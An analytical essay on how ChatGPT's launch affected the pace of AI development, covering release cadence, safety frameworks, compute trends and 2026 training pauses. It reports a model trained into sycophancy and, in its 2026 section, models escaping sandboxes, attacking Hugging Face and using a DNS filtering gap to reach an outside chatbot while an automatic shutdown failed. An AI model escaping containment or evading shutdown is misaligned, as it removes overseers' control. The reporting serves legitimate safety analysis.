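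Turley's argument about lower stakes depends on how quickly the company notices a fault. Suppose a company makes k releases a year, each with a probability p of a serious fault, and a fault does h units of harm a day until the company removes it after d days. The expected harm in a year is

k × p × h × d

If a company makes one release a year, with a 10% chance of a fault that takes 90 days to fix, the expected harm is 9h, where h is the harm a fault does per day. With 20 releases, the same 10% chance of a fault in each and three days to fix it, the expected harm is 6h, so frequent releases are safer. But if the company checks each release less and the chance of a fault rises to 20%, the expected harm is 12h. The frequent releases also do far more harm than the single one if faults go unnoticed for a month.

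This happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT flatter its users. Andrew Mayne, the podcast's host, recalled people saying ChatGPT had told them their IQ was 190. Mark Chen explained that OpenAI trained the model to prefer answers that would get a thumbs-up, and that the model learns to please people if the company balances this signal badly. He thought OpenAI had handled the episode well because it caught the problem early and only a small fraction of its heaviest users had noticed.

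OpenAI began withdrawing the update after about three days. That is very fast by hardware standards, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of weekly users by then, so even three days exposed many people to the fault. Public use revealed how serious the fault was, but OpenAI had a warning before the launch. It later admitted that some of its expert testers had felt the model was slightly off. It released the update anyway because its other tests and a trial with users looked good.

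### More releases, earlier access and less checking

The software comparison combines three changes that people often treat as one: releasing models more often, giving the public earlier access to them, and checking each one less. A company can do the first without the second, and can do both without the third. The evidence for the three is quite uneven.

Releases became more frequent. OpenAI took 16 months to get from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and another 33 to reach GPT-4. In 2025 it released GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, as well as smaller models and unnumbered updates. Some of these were modest improvements, so the count overstates how much faster the technology was moving. OpenAI had also updated its models for developers several times before ChatGPT, but the general public had never had a language model that changed every few weeks.

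Measured from the announcement, as in the table, the public clearly got access earlier. Measuring from the end of training is harder because companies rarely publish that date. ChatGPT's underlying model was about ten months old when the public got it, older than GPT-4 was at its launch. OpenAI had previously admitted developers and approved testers before ordinary users, but with ChatGPT, ordinary users could start on the first day.

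The evidence on pre-release checks is mixed. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date, though the company denied cutting corners. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to assess its newest models, down from months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Google also sped up its reviews after its code red.

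OpenAI published no system card for ChatGPT but has published one for most of its major models since. By 2024 it was also routinely testing whether its models could help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, for which it had no established procedure in 2022. So companies seem to run more kinds of tests than before but give people less time to run them. Automated tests can make up for some of the lost time, because a computer can put thousands of known questions to a model overnight, but they are less useful for finding problems that nobody has thought to ask about.

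### Attempts at restraint in 2023

In an open letter published on 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories, who included Elon Musk and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, wanted the pause to be public and verifiable. They asked governments to impose one if the laboratories did not agree quickly.

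The letter was not binding, and no government imposed a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, so a pause would have disrupted its work relatively little at that point. It would have disrupted Google's more. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, and in December it reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. Musk signed the letter at about the time he was founding his own AI company, xAI.

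In July, the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to have people inside and outside the company test new models before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights from theft, report publicly on what their models could and could not do, and develop ways to mark AI-generated material. These commitments went beyond what OpenAI had done for ChatGPT. But the companies did not agree on how long to test or what result would stop a release, and they faced no penalty for breaking their promises. In October, President Biden issued an executive order that required developers of very large models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

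The companies' own safety frameworks went further, at least on paper. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind a similar document in May 2024. In each, the company names dangerous abilities, such as giving serious help to someone making a biological weapon, and tests its models for them. If a model has one of these abilities, the company promises to have certain safeguards in place before releasing it or, at higher levels of ability, before developing it further.

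A framework binds only the company that wrote it, and that company can rewrite it. In April 2025, OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The third version of Anthropic's policy requires the company to delay development as needed, but only until it has used up its lead. Armstrong and colleagues had reached the same result in their model of a race, where the leading team can be only as careful as its lead allows. The companies are open about competition in these clauses, but the clauses weaken the frameworks when the race is closest.

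The open letter, the White House commitments and the safety frameworks would not have stopped ChatGPT. The letter did not cover models less capable than GPT-4, the commitments applied only to models more powerful than any already released, and GPT-3.5 had no ability that would have triggered a safety framework. ChatGPT's problems came from its popularity, while almost all the reforms of 2023 dealt with how capable a model was.

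### OpenAI's code red

At the start of December 2025, three years after ChatGPT had alarmed Google, Altman declared a code red at OpenAI in response to Google's Gemini. He told staff to concentrate on making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and better at adapting to individual users, and postponed work on advertising and on AI agents for shopping and health. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 less than two weeks later, on 11 December, though it said it had been working on the model for months.

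The order was narrower than Google's, since OpenAI put several products aside to improve the one it already had. It still shows how much competitors affected OpenAI's timetable, even after it had become the market leader. This time OpenAI was responding to a known threat rather than a rumour, and Altman described it in a memo to the whole staff.

### The slowdowns of 2026

By the following summer, the heads of the same companies were discussing how to slow down. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June that Anthropic wanted the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. OpenAI argued the same week that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", had to set the rules.

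In July, it emerged that an unreleased OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment used for testing, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" cyberattack abilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). The company paused some work and slowed Astra's development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gave both events as reasons for stronger safeguards and cited the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework.

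This is the best evidence so far that a safety framework can affect a company's pace, but the effect on the release was brief. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*), no more than five weeks after the warning. It then temporarily stopped new sign-ups for its $200 subscription, a step it had not taken with ChatGPT in 2022. It did this because Astra's users were straining its computers, not for safety.

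OpenAI also held back training in August, when it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026). In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, Heath (2026) described the company as moving resources towards safety.

The second pause, on 25 September, was broader, covering training, evaluations and any use of the most capable models with tools. Five days earlier, a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, and used it to contact an outside chatbot for help with a question. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and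 a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again. It planned to scrap the training run and start a new one. The Chinese news site Qianlong reported that Anthropic had also paused non-essential training, and had moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, after its own models broke out of test environments.

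Between the two pauses, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He thought progress would still seem fast. Altman publicly supported him and had already discussed with staff whether rival laboratories might coordinate a voluntary pause. Askell and colleagues had thought companies would need this kind of agreement, but agreements between competitors to produce less are legally awkward. TechSpot reported that Altman's support for the proposal had helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

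### 30 November 2026

On ChatGPT's fourth anniversary, Altman wrote that AI had come a long way from the "bumbling preview" of 2022 and that he had more reservations about the next four years (Kanchwala, 2026, *ChatGPT Turns 4*). The same day, he and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that laboratories should agree on limits to how capable AI becomes relative to people, and should have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. Under their proposal, the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

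To measure capability, they proposed using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts a text of N words:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ )

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th word before seeing it. A perplexity of 10 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. Perplexity takes little compute to measure, and the results are hard to dispute if every company uses the same text, but scores on different texts are not comparable.

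ChatGPT's perplexity score would also have given no hint that millions of people were about to start using it, because perplexity mainly reflects what a model learns when it is trained to predict text. That matters less if the aim is to keep people in control of a superintelligent system, which is what Altman and Brockman were writing about. They suggested that the test for passing the first limit should be whether people can still monitor what the models do.

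They also wrote that OpenAI often made safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors followed similar standards, and that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". That is plausible, because rivals could keep training while OpenAI's largest models stood idle, but OpenAI is the only source for it. The proposal does not yet bind anyone. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) noted that the proposal did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

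On the same day, Anthropic announced the more concrete step of delaying its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on capabilities to projects such as alignment. It planned to use the time to improve its methods in those areas and to protect its model weights from theft. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considered a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build the technology first.

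*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help improve future ones. AI now does some of the work of developing AI, so each new model can speed up development of the next as soon as researchers start using it. The wait interrupts that cycle only briefly, but it gives staff a chance to find problems in a model before they rely on it.

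Six weeks is also short next to the six months that the signatories of the 2023 letter wanted. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Amodei called the delay substantial because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A few weeks earlier, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before. At that speed, a six-week delay gives up roughly as much progress as a three-month delay would have in 2025. But Anthropic was speeding up so much that it could lose six weeks and still make more progress over the whole year than it had the year before.

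Investors did not seem to mind the delay, even if it was expensive. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, 11 days after the company listed on the stock market. One day's trading in a newly listed company is poor evidence, and the shares may have risen for other reasons. But if the delay cost Anthropic little, it is a weak signal, as Claude's delay in 2022 may have been.

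### Whether the norm of 2022 still holds

For ordinary products, companies still release most new models on the day they announce them and fix problems after release. No leading developer has gone back to the nine-month timetable of GPT-2. Qianlong reported that ChatGPT and the public API ran as usual during OpenAI's September pause, and Anthropic's delay did not affect the models it was already selling.

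The practice is less settled for the strongest models. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, and OpenAI slowed Astra before launching it. Both decisions resemble OpenAI's long wait before releasing GPT-4 more than its launch of ChatGPT.

The larger change is that the companies are now slowing training, whereas in 2019 and 2022 OpenAI controlled access to finished models. Even a thorough review before release comes too late to prevent harm done during training. Turley's comparison with software assumes that a company can withdraw a product that does not work. That was roughly true of a flattering chatbot, but not of an unreleased model that attacked another company, and in September even OpenAI's own shutdown system did not work.

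Who sets the pace has changed least, since the companies still decide for themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives were driving a race to the bottom, but objected to letting the industry police itself when Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares. In his November essay, Amodei partly conceded the point by asking for legislation that would require testing, place independent evaluators inside companies and limit the speed of development. Anthropic has already started working with such evaluators, who could in principle notice if it broke its word. But Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Without a law, OpenAI will resume training when it is confident in its safeguards, and Anthropic will extend its delay past January only if it is dissatisfied with its own progress.

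## How fast AI would have developed without the launch

ChatGPT's launch probably brought Google's chatbot forward by some months and led Chinese regulators to start again on their rules for generated text. It is much harder to tell whether AI itself advanced any faster. Two people who argued about this in early 2023 initially estimated the speedup at between one week and almost four months.

The question is hard to answer partly because "no launch" can mean several things. In the mildest version, OpenAI keeps to the plan it had until mid-November 2022 and introduces its chatbots with GPT-4 in early 2023. In another, OpenAI keeps selling models to developers but never offers a free chatbot, and another company produces the first big success. In a third, no company offers the public a general chatbot at all.

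The word "pace" is just as vague. Product releases clearly sped up, but a company can release products faster using models it already has. Investment, training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model), the abilities of the best models, and regulation each need separate evidence.

### Training compute before and after

Epoch AI has the longest record of training compute. In May 2024, its *Training compute of frontier AI models* found that the compute used to train notable models had grown about 4.1-fold a year since 2010. The estimate for February 2022 onwards was similar, at 4.4-fold a year, but its 90% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 11.8, so the growth rate could have fallen sharply or more than doubled without the data showing it. Epoch AI also fitted curves with a sudden acceleration or a jump. None was reliably better than steady growth, though Epoch AI could not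 rule out an acceleration.

The largest models give a sharper check. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations and released it in May 2020. Epoch AI extended the trend from there at two growth rates and compared the results with its estimates for the two largest models of 2023:

| | Predicted at 4× a year | Predicted at 5× a year | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 1 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
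| Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ |

GPT-4 is not evidence of the launch's effect, because OpenAI had finished training it three months earlier. Gemini Ultra is better evidence, because Google was still training Gemini in May 2023, well after ChatGPT prompted its internal "code red". The finished model was about as large as the trend before the launch implied.

The trend was also strong before ChatGPT. In Epoch AI's model list, Google's PaLM, from April 2022, used about eight times as much compute as GPT-3, and Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, from December 2021, used about three times as much. Neither had a mass audience, so companies were evidently willing to pay for bigger models without a popular product.

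That willingness might not have lasted. Most of the growth in compute comes from increased spending. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year, which multiplies the bill by 150 in four years. A large company can pay for one PaLM out of its research budget, but it would probably want customers before paying 150 times as much. Growth might have slowed without ChatGPT or something like it, so the steady trend doesn't prove that the launch had no effect.

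Epoch AI now gives a single growth rate for the training compute of frontier language models since 2020, fivefold a year. It also says that the largest data centres take about two years to build, so some of the money companies committed in early 2023 would not have reached their training runs until 2025. A large jump in 2025 should have pushed later models well above the old trend, though a six-year average can still hide a smaller jump.

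### The jump in chip sales

Chip sales changed more visibly. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, compared with 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It says the surge followed the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

If sales had grown 2.5-fold in 2023 instead of sixfold, the industry would have ended the year adding computing power at about 42% of the actual rate. With sales still growing 2.5-fold a year, it would have taken another eleven and a half months to reach the actual end-of-2023 rate.

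ChatGPT caused only part of the surge. Nvidia's new H100 chip, which led it, would have sold well anyway, and GPT-4 would also have increased demand. Investors had also become keener on AI by then, and Chinese companies were ordering billions of dollars' worth of chips. Still, the surge is the best numerical evidence that the launch affected more than the dates of a few products.

The surge in chips barely shows in the size of the largest training runs. One reason is that companies also need chips to run experiments and answer users' questions, and a popular chatbot gets a lot of questions. Another is that training runs can grow faster than the number of chips they use. Epoch AI attributes only 40% to 48% of the growth in training compute to more hardware, depending on how many of the top models it includes. The rest comes from faster chips and longer training runs. The extra chips may also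 have gone to new competitors, which would increase the number of large models but not the size of the largest one.

### A four-month shift in numbers

If compute grows by a factor of g each year, and the launch moved the whole curve forward by m months, then at any later date

compute with the launch / compute without it = g^(m/12)

If compute grows 4.4-fold a year and the launch brought the trend forward by four months, the ratio is 4.4^(1/3), or about 1.6. At fivefold growth it is about 1.7. The largest model of any later month would then have used 60% to 70% more compute than it would have without the launch. The ratio stays the same over time because both curves grow at the same rate and remain four months apart. If the launch did not move the trend, m is zero and the ratio is 1.

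A shift of this size, a factor of 1.6, would not be detectable in the comparison with Gemini Ultra, because the two predictions for December 2023 differ by a factor of two.

The launch could also have changed the growth rate instead of making the same growth happen earlier. If it raised growth from 4-fold to 4.4-fold a year, compute would be 10% higher after one year and 46% higher after four, and the gap would keep widening. But most of the head start would disappear if companies bought chips in 2023 that they would otherwise have bought in 2024, and then ran into the same limits on electricity or factory capacity.

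### If OpenAI had waited for GPT-4

This is the most realistic alternative, since it was OpenAI's plan until two weeks before the launch. Altman says the company then expected to release GPT-4 in January, but it came out on 14 March, 15 weeks after ChatGPT.

If GPT-4 and its chatbots would have set off the same rush, the launch of ChatGPT moved events forward by at most 15 weeks. For a 15-week difference, the formula gives a compute ratio of about 1.5. With a release at the end of January, the difference would have been about two months and the ratio 1.3.

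These are upper limits, because much of the work would have gone ahead without a popular chatbot. Microsoft had been studying GPT-4 since late summer 2022, and Meta must have been preparing LLaMA before ChatGPT came out. Turning a large model into an assistant also took little extra compute. Epoch AI's list puts InstructGPT's training compute only about 3% above GPT-3's, so any company that already had a large model could have caught up without a new data centre.

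The rush might even have been faster if it had started later, with GPT-4 and the chat interface arriving together. Altman had feared the shock of that combination. GPT-3.5 alarmed Google's executives, and a much stronger model might have frightened them into making up some of the weeks lost to the later start.

The delay could have been longer than 15 weeks if people had needed to pay for GPT-4 before they had tried a good chatbot. ChatGPT was free from the first day, but GPT-4 was expensive to run, and OpenAI offered it to paying subscribers in March 2023. Without ChatGPT, it might have spread slowly. However, the plan included chatbots for the public, and Microsoft intended to put the same model into a free search engine.

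Waiting for GPT-4 would probably have delayed the rush of products by two to four months and the growth of training compute by less, perhaps only a few weeks.

### If OpenAI had never offered a free chatbot

Without ChatGPT, the public would have depended on companies that were slower or more cautious. Anthropic released Claude after ChatGPT had shown people what such a system could do, so it would probably have waited longer. The best evidence for the length of the delay comes from Google, because Pichai has estimated that it would have launched a chatbot between "a few months" and about nine months after ChatGPT. A nine-month delay would give a compute ratio of 3 if all the growth in that period had depended on a popular chatbot, but not all of it did.

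Microsoft might well have released a chatbot before Google, since it had a stronger model and less to lose in search. But a public chatbot would not necessarily have started a rush. BlenderBot 3 and Character.AI were both open to the public before ChatGPT, and neither started one. A cautious Google product, limited to a few tasks like its LaMDA demonstrations, might not have either. It is therefore hard to estimate when a rush would have begun, even knowing which models were finished.

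Keeping every company from offering a chatbot would have required a law or an agreement between competitors. Even then, companies could have made money from language models in programming tools, search and office software, as GitHub was already doing with Copilot in 2022. Progress would surely have been slower with less revenue and fewer competitors, but there is no good way to say by how much. People sometimes have in mind something close to Hassabis's ideal of a slower, scientific path to AGI, which would have required far more than the absence of ChatGPT.

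### Christiano and Habryka's estimates

Paul Christiano led work at OpenAI on applying RLHF to language models and left in early 2021. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023), he defended that work against the charge that it had sped up dangerous AI. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments, and the two went on to discuss ChatGPT.

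Habryka thought the launch was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable. It had raised OpenAI's valuation and started a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed much of this effect to RLHF, because he thought it was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3 and that no laboratory without former OpenAI staff had implemented it.

Christiano replied that ChatGPT had made an impact because people badly underestimated what language models could do. He thought the gap between perception and ability "was going to get closed sooner or later", probably when GPT-4 came out. He also thought RLHF had contributed less than the chat format and the easy access. He asked how much credit would be left for GPT-3, the transformer, Google's decisions and everything else that had affected investment if ChatGPT were given so much.

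Google's and DeepMind's work with RLHF up to then supports Habryka's point about former OpenAI staff. DeepMind had trained Sparrow on human feedback, but Geoffrey Irving, the senior author of that work, had led OpenAI's team on the method before Christiano took it over. According to Pichai, Google had no complete version of LaMDA trained with RLHF. Habryka also cited Microsoft's Sydney as an example of what happens without RLHF. Another participant thought the problem was bad training instead, since earlier models without RLHF had not repeated themselves the way Sydney did.

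They came closer to agreement after Habryka explained his figure. He guessed total AI investment in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, counting work inside companies such as Google. That total might vary by 50% from year to year, and successful products might explain half of the variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion. His $10 billion for ChatGPT was therefore 8% to 20% of the variation explained by products.

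Christiano had assumed a much narrower definition of investment. He accepted an increase of 2% to 5% on such a large total, and thought it might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He estimated the whole effect of the launch at one to four weeks, though he said he had not thought about it much.

Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the extra money would go to work aimed much more directly at AGI than most AI investment, and so would count three to five times as much. He also gave some weight to the possibility that ChatGPT had changed the race dramatically. After reading the UBS estimate of 100 million monthly users, he raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half, which would give 12 to 24 weeks if the increase applied to the whole range. OpenAI's own figures at the time were apparently much lower, so that revision rests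 on weak evidence.

Another participant thought Habryka's total was too high. At typical salaries, $50 billion of new investment by one company would mean hiring about 55,000 people, when each of the large companies employed 100,000 to 200,000. He guessed $50 billion for the major companies together. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for new companies would bring the total to $150 billion. An extra $10 billion would then be an increase of about 7%, which would mean a somewhat larger effect by Christiano's method.

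GPT-4 came out 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have started the same rush, Christiano's range implies that each week of delay in the rush would have delayed AGI by 7% to 27% of a week, and Habryka's original range implies 53% to 107%. A figure above 100% requires ChatGPT to have caused something that GPT-4's release would not have caused later. Habryka's revised upper figure of 24 weeks implies 160%.

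Christiano's assumption seems more realistic for a delay of a few months. Companies were already training large models, and research continued while the public was unaware of it. But he made his estimate before the chip surge of 2023, which was much larger than an extra 2% to 5%. An estimate of one to three months is now easier to defend than one week, at least if the alternative to launching ChatGPT was a GPT-4 launch in March 2023.

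Neither estimate accounts very well for the new people who entered AI. Christiano suggested that their arrival might matter more than timelines, and Habryka said he was most worried about the number of companies involved. Wang Huiwen and Wang Xiaochuan were two of the newcomers. Later evidence shows a sudden wave of interest, but not how many such people would have entered after GPT-4 without the launch.

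Changes in people's expectations after the launch are weak evidence of whether it sped up AI development, because ChatGPT could surprise people about what already existed without speeding up later work. In the forum discussion *Have your timelines changed as a result of ChatGPT*, one participant had barely changed his timeline for AGI but now expected narrower systems to transform schools and workplaces sooner.

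### What the measures of capability can show

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, gives figures for how well OpenAI's models predict text, which seem at first to offer a direct test. The figures are log-perplexities, the logarithms of the perplexity scores described earlier, so a lower number means better prediction.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers 13 models from GPT-3.5 onwards, all tested on code that OpenAI had kept out of their training. Log-perplexity on this code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year. This means perplexity itself fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

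This acceleration came more than three years after ChatGPT's launch, and the series has almost no baseline from before it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had both finished training before the launch, so the step between them is the only part of the curve that the launch can't have affected, and two models are too few to establish a trend. The chart also plots models by release date, so GPT-4 appears after the launch even though OpenAI trained it earlier.

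A further problem is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into pieces for the model, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Scores per piece of text are not comparable if the pieces differ, and it is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for this. If it did not, the scores of models trained before the launch can't be compared with those of later models. The test set was also small.

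Taken at face value, the figures suggest that OpenAI's pretraining improved very little in the three years after the launch. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored about the same as GPT-4. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* attributes the slow progress after GPT-4 mostly to OpenAI prioritizing cheaper, faster models. A company with a hugely popular free chatbot has good reason to do that, so ChatGPT's success may have slowed OpenAI's most ambitious work for a while.

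Technical trouble is another explanation. The LessWrong user gw argued in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. On this view, the steep fall in 2026 was mostly delayed progress. ChatGPT may have helped pay for the computers, but the curve can't show how much it contributed because so many other decisions came between the launch and 2026.

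Anthropic's data have the same gap. The company's loss curve, which Kaplan (2026) published in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, begins with Claude 1 in 2023. He also stressed that loss leaves out what a model learns from reinforcement learning after pretraining, which accounts for much of the progress since 2024.

Compute is an incomplete measure as well. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, reports Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 had each used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, often far fewer. That is at most five times as much as GPT-4 used. If training compute had grown fivefold a year from GPT-4, it would have reached 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations by March 2026, 25 times McCandlish's limit. Better methods evidently replaced a great deal of compute, so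 a company could fall far behind the compute trend and still have some of the best models.

Broader tests of ability show progress speeding up in 2024, not at the end of 2022. METR measures the length of the tasks that models can complete, based on how long they take a person. *METR Time Horizons* reports that this length used to double every seven months, but has doubled about every three and a half months in models from 2024 onwards. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview, in September 2024.

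AI companies sped up at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024, the AI blogger nostalgebraist observed that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. ChatGPT's launch affected the whole industry at once, so it does not explain those different dates very well. It could still have helped indirectly by bringing in money and researchers. But the first large, well-measured acceleration came almost two years after the launch, and a new training method is the more obvious cause.

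### Whether early exposure bought time

Earlier public awareness of AI may also have been good for safety. Governments and researchers can't respond to systems they don't know about, and people adapt more easily to several moderate changes than to one large one. This was one of Altman's reasons for releasing the chat interface before GPT-4.

The trade-off can be written down simply. Suppose the launch made the public aware of modern AI a weeks earlier, and made dangerous AI arrive d weeks earlier. The time between awareness and danger then grows by

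a − d

If the alternative was GPT-4 in March, the launch brought awareness forward by about 15 weeks (a). If it also brought AI development forward by one to four weeks (d), as Christiano estimated, society gained 11 to 14 weeks of informed preparation. Habryka's original figure of 8 to 16 weeks for d gives anything from a gain of seven weeks to a loss of one, and a d of 24 weeks gives a loss of nine. A launch can therefore speed up AI and still give society more time to prepare, if it brings awareness forward by more than it brings AI forward.

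Christiano argued that if companies underestimate AI for years and spend little on it, progress can jump suddenly once they notice its value and quickly increase their spending. He thought it would be considerably safer for the first transformative model to cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because a company already spending $10 billion can't easily multiply its budget by ten, while one spending $1 billion might do so within a year or two. He also expected most useful safety work to happen on models close to being dangerous, so he put less value on extra weeks early on, when few people were working on the problem.

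The weak point in this argument is that early spending uses up room for later growth but also builds chip factories, trains engineers and creates companies that need to keep growing. If that spending attracts more investment, as ChatGPT's success seems to have done, later growth may be no slower than it would otherwise have been.

Habryka also feared that Google and Microsoft would make regulation harder once they were racing. Another participant replied that very large companies often welcome rules that they can afford to follow and smaller competitors can't, and that a series of startling products might increase public support for regulation.

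Both can cite later events as evidence. Within months of ChatGPT's launch, China was drafting new rules and the White House was collecting voluntary commitments, and both would probably have come later without the launch. By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were asking governments for binding limits. But the American executive order of October 2023 lasted only 15 months, and in September 2026 Trump still refused to slow development. Extra warning is useful only if governments act on it, and a gain of three months is short compared with the years that the United States has already let pass.

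Safety researchers gained some time too, because public use showed them jailbreaks and false answers sooner.

### Data that would separate the cases

The most useful evidence would be the budgets that Google, Microsoft and Meta must have had in October 2022 for buying chips in 2023 and 2024. The more sharply the companies revised those budgets between December and March, the larger the effect of the launch, which was small if the budgets already included most of the increase. Nvidia's records of when customers placed orders could also be used to measure the effect, and to separate demand for a faster chip from demand for more chips.

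Hiring records could help show whether ChatGPT caused researchers to move to language models, provided they showed when each researcher moved and what they had worked on before. A rise in moves that began in early 2022 would be evidence against this, and a sharp rise in the first weeks of 2023 would be evidence for it. A second jump after the release of GPT-4 would suggest that many of the people who moved after ChatGPT would have done so a few months later anyway.

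OpenAI could fill the gap in its own curve fairly easily by testing GPT-2 and GPT-3 on the same code and correcting for the different tokenizers. Dating each model by the end of its training would also help. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asked for the same curve plotted against training compute. That plot would show whether the models improved because OpenAI spent more on them or because it found better methods, but not how much OpenAI would have spent without ChatGPT.

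Comparing fields might help show how fast AI would have developed without the launch. Epoch AI records whether a model is for language, images, biology or games. If compute for language models had risen relative to the other fields after November 2022, ChatGPT would be a likely cause. The comparison would need care, because companies can move resources between fields. A company that moved its chips from protein research to chatbots would increase compute for language models and reduce it for biology, without adding any to AI as a whole.
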